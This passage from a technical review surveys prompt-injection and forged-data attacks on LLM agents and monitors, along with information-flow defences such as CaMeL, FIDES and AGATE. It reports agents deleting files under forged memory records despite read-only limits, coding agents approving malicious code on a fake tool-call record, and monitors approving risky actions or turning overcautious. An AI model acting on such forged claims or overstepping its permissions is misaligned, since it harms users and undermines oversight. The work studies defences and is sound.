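| Blatant attack in a note | 57% | 17% |
| Note containing no command | 71% | 18% |
| All four | 61% | 14% |

The command-free note was at least as effective as the blatant attacks. Qwen-2.5-14B resisted the blatant note in all 24 trials but reversed its conclusion in 58% of trials with the command-free note. This is consistent with resistance to commands giving little protection against false claims.

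The hardened prompt is harder to reconcile with that argument, since it cut the success rate of the command-free note from 71% to 18%. But besides marking the note as untrusted, it included an instruction about which of two conflicting answers to believe. The developer could write that instruction because the prompt contained an answer already known to be correct. Huang and Deng did not test the two parts separately. A reviewer that receives an audit report rarely has a proven answer to compare it with, and wouldn't need the report if it did.

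The hardened prompt also gave less protection when the attacker knew about it. A note designed to dismiss its warning about untrusted text succeeded in 43% of trials, and one posing as a system override succeeded in 22%. The benefit varied by model too. Against the four original attacks, Qwen failed in 1% of trials with the hardened prompt and gpt-oss-20B in 26%. Huang and Deng tested no frontier models.

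In 57% of the reversals under the ordinary prompt, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion from it. Software that compared only the repeated verdict with the solver's would have missed these cases. The hardened prompt reduced reversals from 295 to 68, but about half of the remaining ones were of this kind. Because the right conclusion follows mechanically from the solver's verdict, Huang and Deng recommend that code, rather than the model, write the conclusion.

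### Reliability labels on search results

In a search test, Yang and colleagues replaced the true answer in the results with a false one, so a model that doubted the results could rely only on its own knowledge. They labelled the results with a source name or a reliability rating and told six models to take the labels into account.

On average, the models adopted 75.4% of false answers when the results had no label, 74.9% when the label was "High" and 70.3% when it was "Low". Every model adopted fewer false answers under "Low" than under "High", but the average difference was small. Numerical ratings had an even smaller effect, with adoption of 71.5% for a rating of 0.10 and 73.7% for 0.95. The named source also made little difference, as models adopted 72.4% of false answers attributed to Wikipedia and 71.1% of those attributed to X.

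The ratings on the labels may not explain all of the improvement over unlabelled results. Adoption by GPT-OSS-20B fell from 81.4% to 74.6% even when the label was "High", perhaps because the instruction to consider labels made the model more careful. The test also assumed that somebody already knew which results deserved a low rating, but a search provider fooled by an attacker would attach the wrong label.

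### Losing the word "unverified"

A label on a single claim can have a much larger effect. Hu tested this with 40 risky actions that would be legitimate only with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to company data. Each request came with a note that the action was authorised. Eleven models acted as safety monitors and approved or refused each request. For the open models, Hu measured the probability that the monitor assigned to approval. For the two commercially hosted models, Hu sampled five answers and measured the share that approved.

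| Monitor | No claim | Claim marked "unverified" | Claim alone | Claim marked "verified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (hosted) | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini (hosted) | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

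Removing the warning raised Qwen2.5-14B's approval of risky actions from 9% to 98%, a larger effect than on Llama-3.1-8B. Without the warning, both monitors treated the claim of authorisation almost the same as a verified one. Five of the 11 monitors responded clearly to the warning, but most of the others approved readily despite it. Qwen2.5-3B approved almost nothing when nobody claimed authorisation and almost everything when somebody did, even if the claim was labelled "unverified".

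The version without the warning also left out the name of the agent that had made the claim, so the word "unverified" may not explain the whole difference. In a follow-up, Hu labelled the claim as coming from the requester but did not call it unverified. With that label, Llama's approval was 19%, well below the 60% for the bare claim, while Qwen2.5-14B's was 87%. An explicit warning reduced approval to zero in all three monitors tested. For at least some models, then, naming the source of a claim works less well than saying that nobody has checked it.

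The warning also made monitors refuse legitimate work, lowering Llama's approval of 16 safe requests from 70% to 40%. These monitors seem to have become more cautious in general, without getting better at telling safe requests from risky ones.

Hu repeated the test with nine open monitors on two existing sets of harmful requests, WildGuard and ATBench. A claim of authorisation without a warning raised average approval from 15.6% to 29.8% on WildGuard and from 53.0% to 73.5% on ATBench. With the warning, approval was 22.5% and 62.9%, still higher than with no claim, so an attacker could benefit from an honestly labelled claim on these requests.

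### How ordinary processing removes the warning

In Hu's counts, memory notes lost more warnings than summaries did. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the five summarisers, caused nearly all the outright losses in summaries, while three of the others lost none in 12 summaries each. Two language models judged whether each warning had survived.

When Hu connected a summariser, a memory step and a monitor, approval of risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%, depending on the monitor. Refusals of safe requests fell to zero, whereas the same monitors had refused 47–100% of them with the warning in place.

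Hu tried several ways to preserve the warning or restore its effect:

- **Adding the warning back at the end.** In the 15 cases per monitor where processing had removed the warning, this lowered approval by 15 to 27 points, but it remained at 41 to 69%. Putting the warning next to the claim seemed to work better, though only four cases per monitor allowed the comparison.
- **Storing the status in a separate field.** One summariser, Llama-3.1-8B, preserved the warning every time in ordinary prose but only 10% of the time in a JSON field. With Qwen2.5-7B the pattern was reversed: the warning survived in at most 25% of prose summaries and at least 85% of those with a JSON field.
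- **Asking the summariser to preserve the status.** This removed the problem for Llama and Mistral summarisers but only reduced it for Qwen models.
- **Telling the monitor to reject unverified authorisation.** Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B no longer approved more actions when the warning was missing. For Qwen2.5-1.5B the effect of losing the warning grew. Llama began refusing many safe requests whose authorisation was marked as verified.

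A developer would therefore have to test each combination of summariser and monitor, and retest after changing either model. Hu concludes that the system should attach the status to the claim as structured data, and that the monitor should read it directly. A JSON field that a summariser can rewrite does not qualify, because code would have to preserve the field. Hu did not build such a system. Most of the monitors were small open models, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

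### Competing claims of authority

Sometimes a prompt contains two statements that both claim authority. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) studies a file-managing agent whose memory an attacker could write to. In the main tests, one memory record said to preserve a folder, while a forged record claimed higher authority and said to delete it. The October 2026 version withdraws several of the first version's conclusions, including the claim that models recognise a forgery and act on it anyway.

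Most of these tests concern commands, but one isolates the effect of a false verdict. The system prompt gave the agent read-only access, the user asked for a deletion, and only the memory record varied between conditions. A record saying that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised led to a deletion attempt in 53 of 150 trials. The agent made no attempts when the record instead gave a plausible practical reason for the deletion, or when there was no record. GPT-4.1-mini made 50 of the 53 attempts, GPT-5.1 made three and GPT-5.5 made none. The false permission worked because it appeared to lift the system prompt's restriction, which a practical reason did not do.

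Resistance to forged authority could depend on how the forged message was written. GPT-5.5 never deleted the files when the forged record used conspicuous headings and urgent language, but it deleted them in 81 to 100% of trials when Leong rewrote the record in the tone of a routine notice. One of the calm versions claimed no authority and still succeeded in 84% of trials, so the model had probably learned to refuse a familiar style of attack without judging whether the sender had authority. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted three of four rewritten attacks but deleted the files in 69.3% of trials when the deletion was one item in an ordinary task list.

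Leong also let a language model search for ways around a prompt-based defence. Within 50 attempts against GPT-4.1-mini, it found a record that defeated that model's strongest defence every time. The search made no progress against Claude Sonnet 5 in 900 attempts.

Across 29 models and 50 varied forged records, the average rate of deletion attempts was 1.2% counting only calls that named the protected folder, 12.9% counting also calls that would have deleted a folder containing it, and 20.2% counting every deletion call. Leong chose the second definition after seeing the data. When the system prompt explicitly prohibited deletion and the attacks were new, 15 models attempted deletion in 1.8% of trials. These figures suggest that many models usually resist, but that a success rate for this kind of attack means little without its test conditions.

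A model's internal activity contains information about the markers. In four open models, a simple classifier could identify from this activity whether text was formatted as a system message, a user message, a retrieved document or a memory, with 97.5 to 100% accuracy. A stricter test found that such a classifier could be responding to the wording that introduced each source. Altering the internal activity associated with the source changed none of 1,895 outputs, but the scoring counted only whether the tool's name appeared. It remains unknown whether the markers affect what these models do.

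### Forged metadata

An attacker may also be able to forge the markers. When an agent fetches an email, the tool returns the sender's address, which the email service supplies, together with the message, which the sender controls. An agent that trusts only certain senders must be able to tell the two fields apart.

Ordinary software does this with exact rules about punctuation. A language model infers from the text where one record probably ends and the next begins. An attacker can therefore write a message containing what looks like a second email from somebody the user trusts. The email program correctly treats it all as one message, but the model may see two. Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection, and write the difference from ordinary prompt injection roughly as follows:

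planted command: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

forged data: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

A prompt can contain an instruction, trusted data such as a sender's address, and untrusted data such as the message text. An attacker who adds text to the untrusted data can make the model treat that text as part of the instruction or as data from a trusted tool. Training the model to separate instructions from data does not teach it to separate trusted data from untrusted data.

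One attack closely resembles the missing length check. The attacker submitted malicious code with a description containing a fake record of a tool call. According to the record, the agent had already fetched the code, and the code was harmless. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all accepted the record and approved the change without opening the real code. In another attack, a comment in a public software discussion appeared to come from one of the project's maintainers, and the same three agents ran the command it recommended.

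All three agents asked the user for confirmation first, but this gave little protection because their explanation repeated the model's mistaken reading. A signature on the tool's response would not have helped either, since the attacker's text was a genuine part of that response. An execution log kept by code could have exposed the fake tool call, because the log would have had no entry for it.

Choi and colleagues also tested six models from late 2025 on 157 questions about structured data, such as who wrote a comment. Forged entries changed the answer in 31.3 to 43.3% of attacks on JSON data and 33.3 to 100% of attacks on web pages. The punctuation did not have to be right, as five variants of it succeeded at similar rates against GPT-5.2 on JSON data, between 35.8 and 43.3%. It mattered more that the forged fields looked like a complete record, and success fell to between 11.8 and 20.0%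 when they did not.

### Defences against forged metadata

In AgentDojo, Choi and colleagues compared several defences against 108 forged-data attacks on an agent running GPT-5.2. Planted commands succeeded less than 1% of the time, whichever defence was used and even when there was none.

| Defence | How it works | Successful forged-data attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
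| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Filters text that looks like an injected command | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A model checks that actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent plans before it reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable code to each field name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | A separate model without tools reads outside data | 25.0% |
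| CaMeL, normal mode | Also tracks where values came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Code restricts the agent's actions | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Also tracks indirect influence between values | 0.0% |

The filter detected 35% of the planted commands and none of the forged data. AlignmentCheck also failed, because the agent was still doing the user's task and its actions looked appropriate. It flagged 14 of the 108 attacks but identified the forged data as the cause in only one.

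Random field names work best among these defences that rely on the model reading a marker. Code adds a fresh random suffix to names such as "sender", and the prompt tells the model to trust only fields with that suffix. In the simpler question-answering test, this cut successful attacks on JSON data to 3% or less. ChatGPT Atlas, a web-browsing agent, resisted one of the attacks because it gives page elements random identifiers. The defence worked less well in AgentDojo because some attacks added a false item to a list. For example, an agent asked to total a user's transactions included the false one even though its fields lacked the suffix.

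The suffix also only proves that a field came from the tool. If a corrupted auditor writes in its own report that the length check exists, the field containing that report will still have the correct suffix.

Removing punctuation from untrusted text was less practical. It stopped nearly all attacks on JSON data in the question-answering test, but it also damaged web addresses and file paths, which lowered accuracy without an attack from 81–85% to 68–72%.

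Random field names had little effect on ordinary work in AgentDojo. The agent completed 83.3% of harmless tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence. CaMeL's strict mode, which enforces its labels in code, stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of harmless tasks.

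## Enforcing trust in code outside the model

CaMeL's strict mode stopped every forged-data attack in the tests by Choi and colleagues. Its design assumes that a model may believe anything it reads, so ordinary code blocks the actions a false belief would lead to. This protection does not depend on the model noticing a marker in the prompt.

Security researchers call this approach information-flow control, and it is much older than language models. Every value in the system carries a label that records how much the system trusts it. Less trusted data should not influence an action that requires more trusted inputs. *SPA* traces this rule to Biba's work on integrity, which here means trustworthiness.

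### How trust labels spread

When a program or a model combines several values, the output gets the lowest trust level among its inputs:

trust(output) = min(trust(input₁), …, trust(inputₙ))

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) uses five levels of trust. From lowest to highest, they are tool descriptions, results from untrusted tools, results from trusted tools, the user's input and the developer's system instructions. Tool descriptions rank lowest because whoever runs a tool server can rewrite them.

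In the length-check example, suppose an outside contributor submits the code. The levels would then be as follows.

| Value | Where it comes from | Trust level |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's standing instructions | The developer | 5 |
| Request to review the change | The user | 4 |
| Submitted code | An outside contributor, through an untrusted tool | 2 |
| Audit report | The auditor's instructions (5) and the submitted code (2) | 2 |
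| Reviewer's verdict | The instructions (5), the request (4), the code (2) and the report (2) | 2 |

If merging requires level 4, code blocks the merge, however confident the reviewing model is that the length check exists. The label also stays in place if a summariser drops the word "unverified" from the audit report, because code gives the summary the same level as the report, which is level 2.

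The rule does not depend on whether the report is true. An honest report on sound code would also have level 2, so the rule would block that merge too. If outsiders had submitted all 100 changes in the earlier example, the unsafe action rate would fall to zero and the false rejection rate would rise to 100%.

Low-trust labels also spread quickly inside an ordinary agent. The model reads everything in one context, so everything it writes after reading a single untrusted page is labelled low-trust. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), CaMeL and a later system, FIDES, avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. Both assume that the user, the planning model and the tools' software are trustworthy. If an attacker takes over a tool whose results count as trusted, the tool's false results are still labelled as trusted.

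### CaMeL

CaMeL comes from Google DeepMind and builds on a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and a second model reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that contains all the tool calls the task may need.
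2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It stores what the tools return in variables, and the planning model never reads their contents.
3. When the program needs a fact from free text, the interpreter passes the text to the second model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer in another variable.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it, and carries the tags over to anything computed from that value.
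5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

In one example, the program reads a chat channel, uses the second model to find Bob's email address there, and sends Bob a message. An attacker who posts in the channel can change the address but can't add a tool call to the program. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would stop the message, because the address came from the channel.

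An injected verdict can get past both protections. Suppose the reviewer's program runs the auditor and merges change 417 if the answer is "safe". The number 417 came from the user, so a policy that checks the merge's arguments allows the merge. The false verdict only determines whether the merge runs, and is not one of the arguments the policy checks.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this branch steering and do not count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee, because the merge was already in the plan. CaMeL's strict mode does cover it. As *PolicySniff* (2026) explains, that mode also tracks control dependencies, so an action inside an "if" statement depends on whatever the condition depended on. The merge would inherit the auditor's low trust, and a policy could block it. However, Choi and colleagues measured a large loss of harmless work in this mode.

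CaMeL's normal mode also leaves many tasks unfinished. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, without attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 others, the program did not do what the user had asked, which a better planning model might fix. Policies blocked most of the remaining 26.

Their own system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it runs, so it can enforce rules about the order of steps. One rule lets a security agent cut a computer off from the network only after requesting approval from the incident team. In one test, the user told the agent to skip the approval, writing that a colleague suspected the computer was compromised. CaMeLoT rejected the resulting program, while a simplified version of CaMeL allowed it. However, the rule requires only that the program request approval, so a program that ignored a refusal would also pass unless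 the approval tool itself halted it.

### Passing labels between agents

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its protection can fail when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected a database agent, an orchestrator and a notification agent, each running CaMeL. The orchestrator's program put a summary of the database in its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the request as trusted instructions from its user, so it followed a command planted in the database and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider.

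They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one untrusted tool has some user request that lets untrusted data reach another agent's instructions.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a message that the receiving agent's planner reads and a set of variables that the planner doesn't read. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output and keeps the source tags on the variables as they pass between agents. Without this, the lowest-trust rule would not hold in a pipeline after the first handoff.

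Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models against 949 planted commands each. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence.

On 112 multi-step professional tasks without attacks, running CaMeL separately in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. The researchers set no policies on data and tested only commands, so these results do not show how well the system would stop false verdicts.

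### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) developed FIDES at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The planning model in FIDES works in the usual loop, choosing one action, reading the result and then choosing the next, so it does not require a complete plan in advance.

Code compares the label on each new result with the label on everything the model has read so far. If the result is less trusted, code stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or ask a separate model that has no tools to extract something from it. The model can also read the variable itself, but its whole context then becomes less trusted, and code refuses any consequential action that requires trusted input.

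Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion rates below are averages of the four task suites.

| Planner | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The checks provided the security, and hiding text in variables let the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES had a task completion rate 16 points higher than an ordinary agent under the same checks.

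Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that any AgentDojo attack used, which favoured FIDES because a developer has to guess which fields an attacker will choose. They also did not count attacks that changed the wording of an answer but not the agent's actions. Many injected verdicts are of that kind, such as a false claim in a report that another agent will read.

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), developers can have the system ask a person when a tool call breaks a rule, naming the tool and the label that caused the block. This is safer than relying on the agent's explanation, which repeated the model's mistake in Choi and colleagues' tests. But the label shows only that untrusted text was involved, so in the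 running example the person would still have to find out whether the length check exists. This release also treats results from unlabelled tools as trusted, so a developer who forgot to label the auditor's output would have no protection against a false report.

### Approvals that text cannot create

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses false claims of permission, like the refund that a department head had supposedly approved. The operator declares in advance which actions the agent may take, and any other action needs approval. That approval must be an event in the host program, such as a user confirming a pending request.

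Code stores each approval with a hash of the exact tool call, the session, an expiry time and the number of uses left. By default, an approval lasts 30 minutes and can be used three times. A sentence in an email or a memory note can't create such a record, and a real approval for one refund doesn't cover a different recipient or amount.

In one scenario, a forged memory note said that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. AGATE denied the refund when the operator had declared no tools in advance. When the operator had declared the refund tool in general terms, the agent didn't need approval, so the check did not apply. The protection therefore depends on how narrowly the operator sets permissions.

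AGATE also searches the arguments of outgoing calls for text copied from outside sources. This is weaker than a label that follows a value through every change. In another scenario, the search blocked a request to delete emails permanently, but the agent then rewrote the parameters and its next request reached the deletion tool. (The tool was a harmless stand-in.)

Zhang and colleagues mostly counted denied calls, which does not measure how many attacks AGATE prevented. In 12 business scenarios, the approval check denied five calls when the operator had declared 22 tools and 11 when the operator had declared none. They did not measure how much legitimate work the stricter setting would stop. In six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, the search for copied text denied at least one call, usually because the task involved reusing text from a file.

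### Labelling text when a tool decodes it

An attacker can hide text in an image, such as a logo in an email signature, where filters that read only text will miss it. When a tool extracts the text, it looks like any other tool result. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) proposes decode-time provenance binding, which labels the text as untrusted when the tool extracts it.

Trusted code sits between the agents and their tools. It signs each label and records which earlier values each result depends on. The agents hold only reference numbers. Before a sensitive call, the code traces the call's inputs through its records and blocks the call if any input, or anything else the agent has read, came from an untrusted extraction.

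One of their tests shows why the code must keep its own record. An orchestrator compromised by a hidden instruction tried to export secrets, presenting a genuine "trusted" label that belonged to an unrelated configuration file. Code that checked only this label allowed the export because the signature was valid. Code that consulted its own record found the hidden text in the orchestrator's context and blocked the call.

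All 24 hidden instructions succeeded against an undefended pipeline, and 62.5% succeeded against a keyword filter. None succeeded against the full system. A simpler label tracker also stopped all 24, but it would fail if an attacker could forge labels in transit between systems.

The system blocked one of three legitimate tasks, a payment that used an invoice number extracted from an image. All three went through once an authorised, logged step could mark that specific number as trusted. Three tasks are too few to estimate a false rejection rate.

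By default, only results from registered decoding tools start out untrusted, so a false verdict injected as a comment in plain source code would start out trusted unless developers also registered the tool that reads it. The system protects only actions, and Yocam and colleagues note that hidden text can still distort a summary. A false verdict can therefore mislead a person or an unprotected system that acts on the summary.

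### When the task depends on an untrusted verdict

These designs work best when the user's request determines the action and untrusted text only supplies content, as when an agent forwards an email. Code review is harder because the agent's decision to act has to depend on the untrusted material. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent. Data-dependent tasks made up 44% of AgentDojo's banking suite and 43% of its Slack suite, but at most 10% of the other two suites.

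FIDES can handle these tasks by limiting the size of the answer. Suppose a user asks the agent to create a calendar event if an email requests a meeting. The separate model reads the email and can return only "yes" or "no". A policy may then let the planning model act on the answer, because one bit is too small to contain a command.

However, a one-bit output can still carry an injected verdict. The attacker in the length-check example only needs to change "unsafe" to "safe", and restricting the auditor to those two words would not make this harder. Costa and colleagues also left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so their results do not show how it performs.

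A system can instead deliberately raise the trust of a particular value. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two kinds of controlled exception: declassification, which permits the release of a specified secret, and endorsement, which allows selected untrusted data to count as trusted for a defined purpose. An injected verdict is a problem of endorsement, so the system needs rules about who may grant endorsement and on what evidence.

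The model that reads untrusted text is a poor choice for deciding whether to trust it, because the text may have manipulated the model. In *Trident* (2026), that model cannot raise the trust of anything it extracts. *Agent libOS* (2026) applies a similar principle to classifiers, which may block an action or refer it for further review but may not authorise it. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could mark a document as trusted after an injection detector clears it, but warn that this could weaken the guarantee. Relying on a detector would be particularly unsafe for verdicts, since the filter Choi and colleagues tested detected none of the forged data.

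The decision to endorse must not depend on the untrusted text either. If a rule trusts any audit report containing the word "verified", an attacker only has to include that word. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) prevents this in its formal language for describing agents. If an untrusted value causes a program to reach an endorsement, the endorsed value remains untrusted.

Better evidence comes from outside the verdict. For a refund, it could be an approval event like AGATE's. For the length check, code could send the compiled program an overlong packet in a sandbox and allow the merge only if the program rejects it. The result still depends on the submitted code, so the developer would have to endorse the result for this purpose. But the attacker would have to write a program that passes the test, which is harder than falsely describing one. The test would cover only this flaw, and the audit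 report would remain untrusted.

A system can also accept an untrusted value but limit the possible damage. In Trident, a model extracts the payment amount from an invoice, and the payment rule accepts it only if it is below a cap. A company could similarly let an agent pay small refunds on unverified claims. Merging code has no obvious equivalent, because a one-line change can open a serious vulnerability.

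### Containing a compromised Validator

Safin and colleagues tested whether code could stop a false approval at the last step of their four-agent pipeline. They used 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, covering 13 kinds of action on a database of 1,000 email records. They ran every task three times in each condition.

With authorisation switched on, the Executor's code required both a signed, single-use token tied to the task and permission from a policy check before it acted. The policy check decided whether the proposed action was allowed without relying on the Validator's verdict or any retrieved document.

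The researchers defined the judgement bypass rate as

JBR = N_b / N_a

where N_a is the number of unsafe tasks under attack and N_b is the number in which the attack skipped or displaced the Validator's real review.

| Attack | Authorisation | Unsafe action rate | Judgement bypass rate | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine replaces the Validator and forges its approval | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
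| Routine replaces the Validator and forges its approval | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Retrieved document contains a false approval | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Retrieved document contains a false approval | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

With authorisation, the forged approval led to no unsafe action in 72 trials of unsafe tasks, even though the Validator remained compromised. The attack's bypass rate is 100% by design, because the malicious routine never calls the model.

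Safin and colleagues tested each check alone to find out which was responsible. They gave the attacker the signing key and ran the 60 tasks once per condition. Signed tokens alone made no difference, since the attacker could sign valid ones. The policy check alone worked as well as both checks together. Safin and colleagues did not test an attacker without the key. Tokens should help against such an attacker, as signed manifests did in Chen and colleagues' experiments when a relay rewrote requirements.

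The zero for unsafe actions shows that the Executor obeyed the main policy, but not that the policy could recognise an unsafe action. That policy copied the safe or unsafe label that the researchers used to score each task. The researchers repeated the test with a hand-written list of permitted actions and the data each could affect, and again no unsafe action went ahead. This second policy had no access to the labels, but the same team wrote both, and its decisions matched the labels on all 60 tasks.

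The false rejection rates show another limit. The pipeline handled every task correctly when the routine approved everything and the policy made the decision, so a list of permissions was enough to sort these tasks. A working Validator could not have improved the result. The length-check example is different because the merge is within the reviewer's permissions. This kind of policy check stops a false verdict from causing actions the policy forbids, but it can't correct the verdict.

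The document attack caused no unsafe action even without defences, so it is weak evidence about authorisation. Authorisation can only block actions that the Validator has approved, so it also can't explain the fall in false rejections from 59.3% to 49.1%. That fall probably reflects variation in the Validator's judgement. The 95% confidence interval for the 49.1% figure runs from 28.1% to 70.0%.

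### Filtering out fabricated approvals

To reduce these false rejections, Safin and colleagues added an Observer between the Researcher and the Validator. The Observer was another call to the model that the Validator used. It removed claims that another agent had already reviewed or approved the task, or that no further oversight was needed. It left the other details in place and could not approve or block anything.

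With authorisation on, the Observer cut false rejections from 49.1% to 7.4%, so the pipeline completed 92.6% of legitimate tasks, up from 50.9%. The judgement bypass rate rose from zero to 4.2%, or about three of the 72 trials of unsafe tasks. The researchers think that, with the conspicuous claim gone, the Validator judged the tasks on their merits and made a few mistakes. The policy check blocked the unsafe actions that the Validator wrongly approved.

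The planted claims were easy to find. In a separate test on 60 clean and 60 altered documents, the Observer classified all of them correctly, and in the pipeline it removed 97.2% of the planted claims. The researchers warn that these results may not hold against an adaptive attack with more plausible wording.

The Observer also can't check whether an approval took place. If agents in a pipeline pass on real approvals as text, it would probably remove those too. The Validator would then have to get them from a source that an attacker can't write to, such as an approval record kept by code.

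## Asking the model to check a verdict before using it

Code outside the model can block a merge, but it usually can't tell whether an auditor's report is true. The reviewing model often can, because it has both the report and the program. In Liu and Gao's code audits, however, deepseek-chat left many false guarantees unchallenged that it could refute when asked to check them. To make models check, researchers have tried adding an instruction to the prompt, having the model commit to its own answer before it sees the verdict, and using a separate call to check each claim against the evidence.

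All three compare the claim with the evidence, regardless of who sent the claim, so they could catch a false report from either a forger or a corrupted sender. They only work if the model has evidence to check the claim against, so none would help with the refund that a department head had supposedly approved.

### Instructions in the prompt

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models, using the same false tool results as before. COMPARE told the model to compare the result with its own knowledge and the task's constraints. VERIFY told it to make a substantially different follow-up call if the result conflicted with either. DISCLOSE told it to report conflicting claims to the user and explain which one it had used. The table gives accuracy when the tool was right and the adoption rate when it was wrong.

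| Tool and measure | No instruction | COMPARE | VERIFY | DISCLOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

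COMPARE reduced adoption most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made models less accurate when those tools were right. VERIFY preserved accuracy, and Yang and colleagues consider it the best balance, but models given this instruction still adopted 70% of the false search answers. The table may also slightly overstate the instructions' effect. When the researchers compared the same search questions with and without each instruction, adoption fell by 5.3 points with COMPARE and 4.0 with VERIFY, rather than the 7.8 and 5.4 in the table.

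The effects differed greatly between models. VERIFY cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of false code outputs from 60.4% to 31.3%, but raised Qwen3-30B's adoption of the sub-agent's false claims from 42.2% to 49.1%. When search results were correct, COMPARE reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 90.7% to 71.5%. When the results were false, the planted answer reached this model on only 204 of 418 questions under COMPARE, compared with 381 under VERIFY. Under COMPARE, the model may often have answered from memory without searching.

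Asking a model to compare a claim with its own knowledge helps only if the model knows something about the subject. The COMPARE instruction cut the adoption of false claims about nineteenth-century novels from 33.0% to 11.4%, but it also lowered accuracy when the models were given correct summaries, from 60.0% to 49.5%. For papers published after the models' training ended, it cut the adoption of false claims only from 58.2% to 54.1%, and VERIFY made no difference.

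Liu and Gao's auditors did not have this problem because the code was in the prompt. Liu and Gao tried four ways of presenting the static analyser's notes to deepseek-chat:

- They told the model to treat every note as unverified and to quote the relevant code before relying on it.
- They reworded each guarantee as something the tool had reported and the model should verify.
- They printed the text of each cited line beside the note.
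- They removed the guarantees and kept only the alarms.

Rewording seemed to work best, raising the model's detection of vulnerable functions from 64% to 82% when the guarantees were false. Telling the model to quote the code added 11 points, but this was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Printing the cited line had no effect, even though the line contradicted the note. Removing the guarantees did not help either, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

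The improvement from rewording did not clearly replicate on 66 vulnerable functions from a new set. Detection rose only from 38% to 45%, with ten functions detected only with the rewording and five only without it. That difference could easily be due to chance. Liu and Gao conclude that they had overestimated the effect because they chose the best of four methods using the same functions on which they measured it. A developer who tries several warnings on one set of examples and keeps the most successful could overestimate its effect in the same way.

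### Committing to an answer first

In the second design, the model audits the function without any notes and gives a verdict. It then receives the notes, a warning that the tool is sometimes wrong, and an instruction to keep its verdict unless a note it has confirmed in the code gives a concrete reason to change. The idea comes from research showing that people rely less on automated advice when they have to decide before seeing it.

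On a set of 237 pairs that Liu and Gao reserved for developing methods, this raised detection by only 5 points when the model was given false guarantees. One likely reason is that deepseek-chat found only 45% of the vulnerable functions without notes in the main study. Its first verdict was therefore often "safe" already, and a false guarantee would seem to confirm it. The design might work better for tasks the model can usually do alone, such as the arithmetic in Yang and colleagues' tests, but Liu and Gao did not try it on such tasks.

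The one advantage of committing first was that it alone made true notes measurably useful, raising accuracy by 5 points when the model received all of them.

### Checking each claim in a separate call

Liu and Gao got their best results by separating the check from the audit. Their method, verify-show, has four steps:

1. A separate call gives the model the function and a numbered list of the analyser's claims. It does not ask whether the function is vulnerable.
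2. The model quotes the code that decides each claim and marks the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear.
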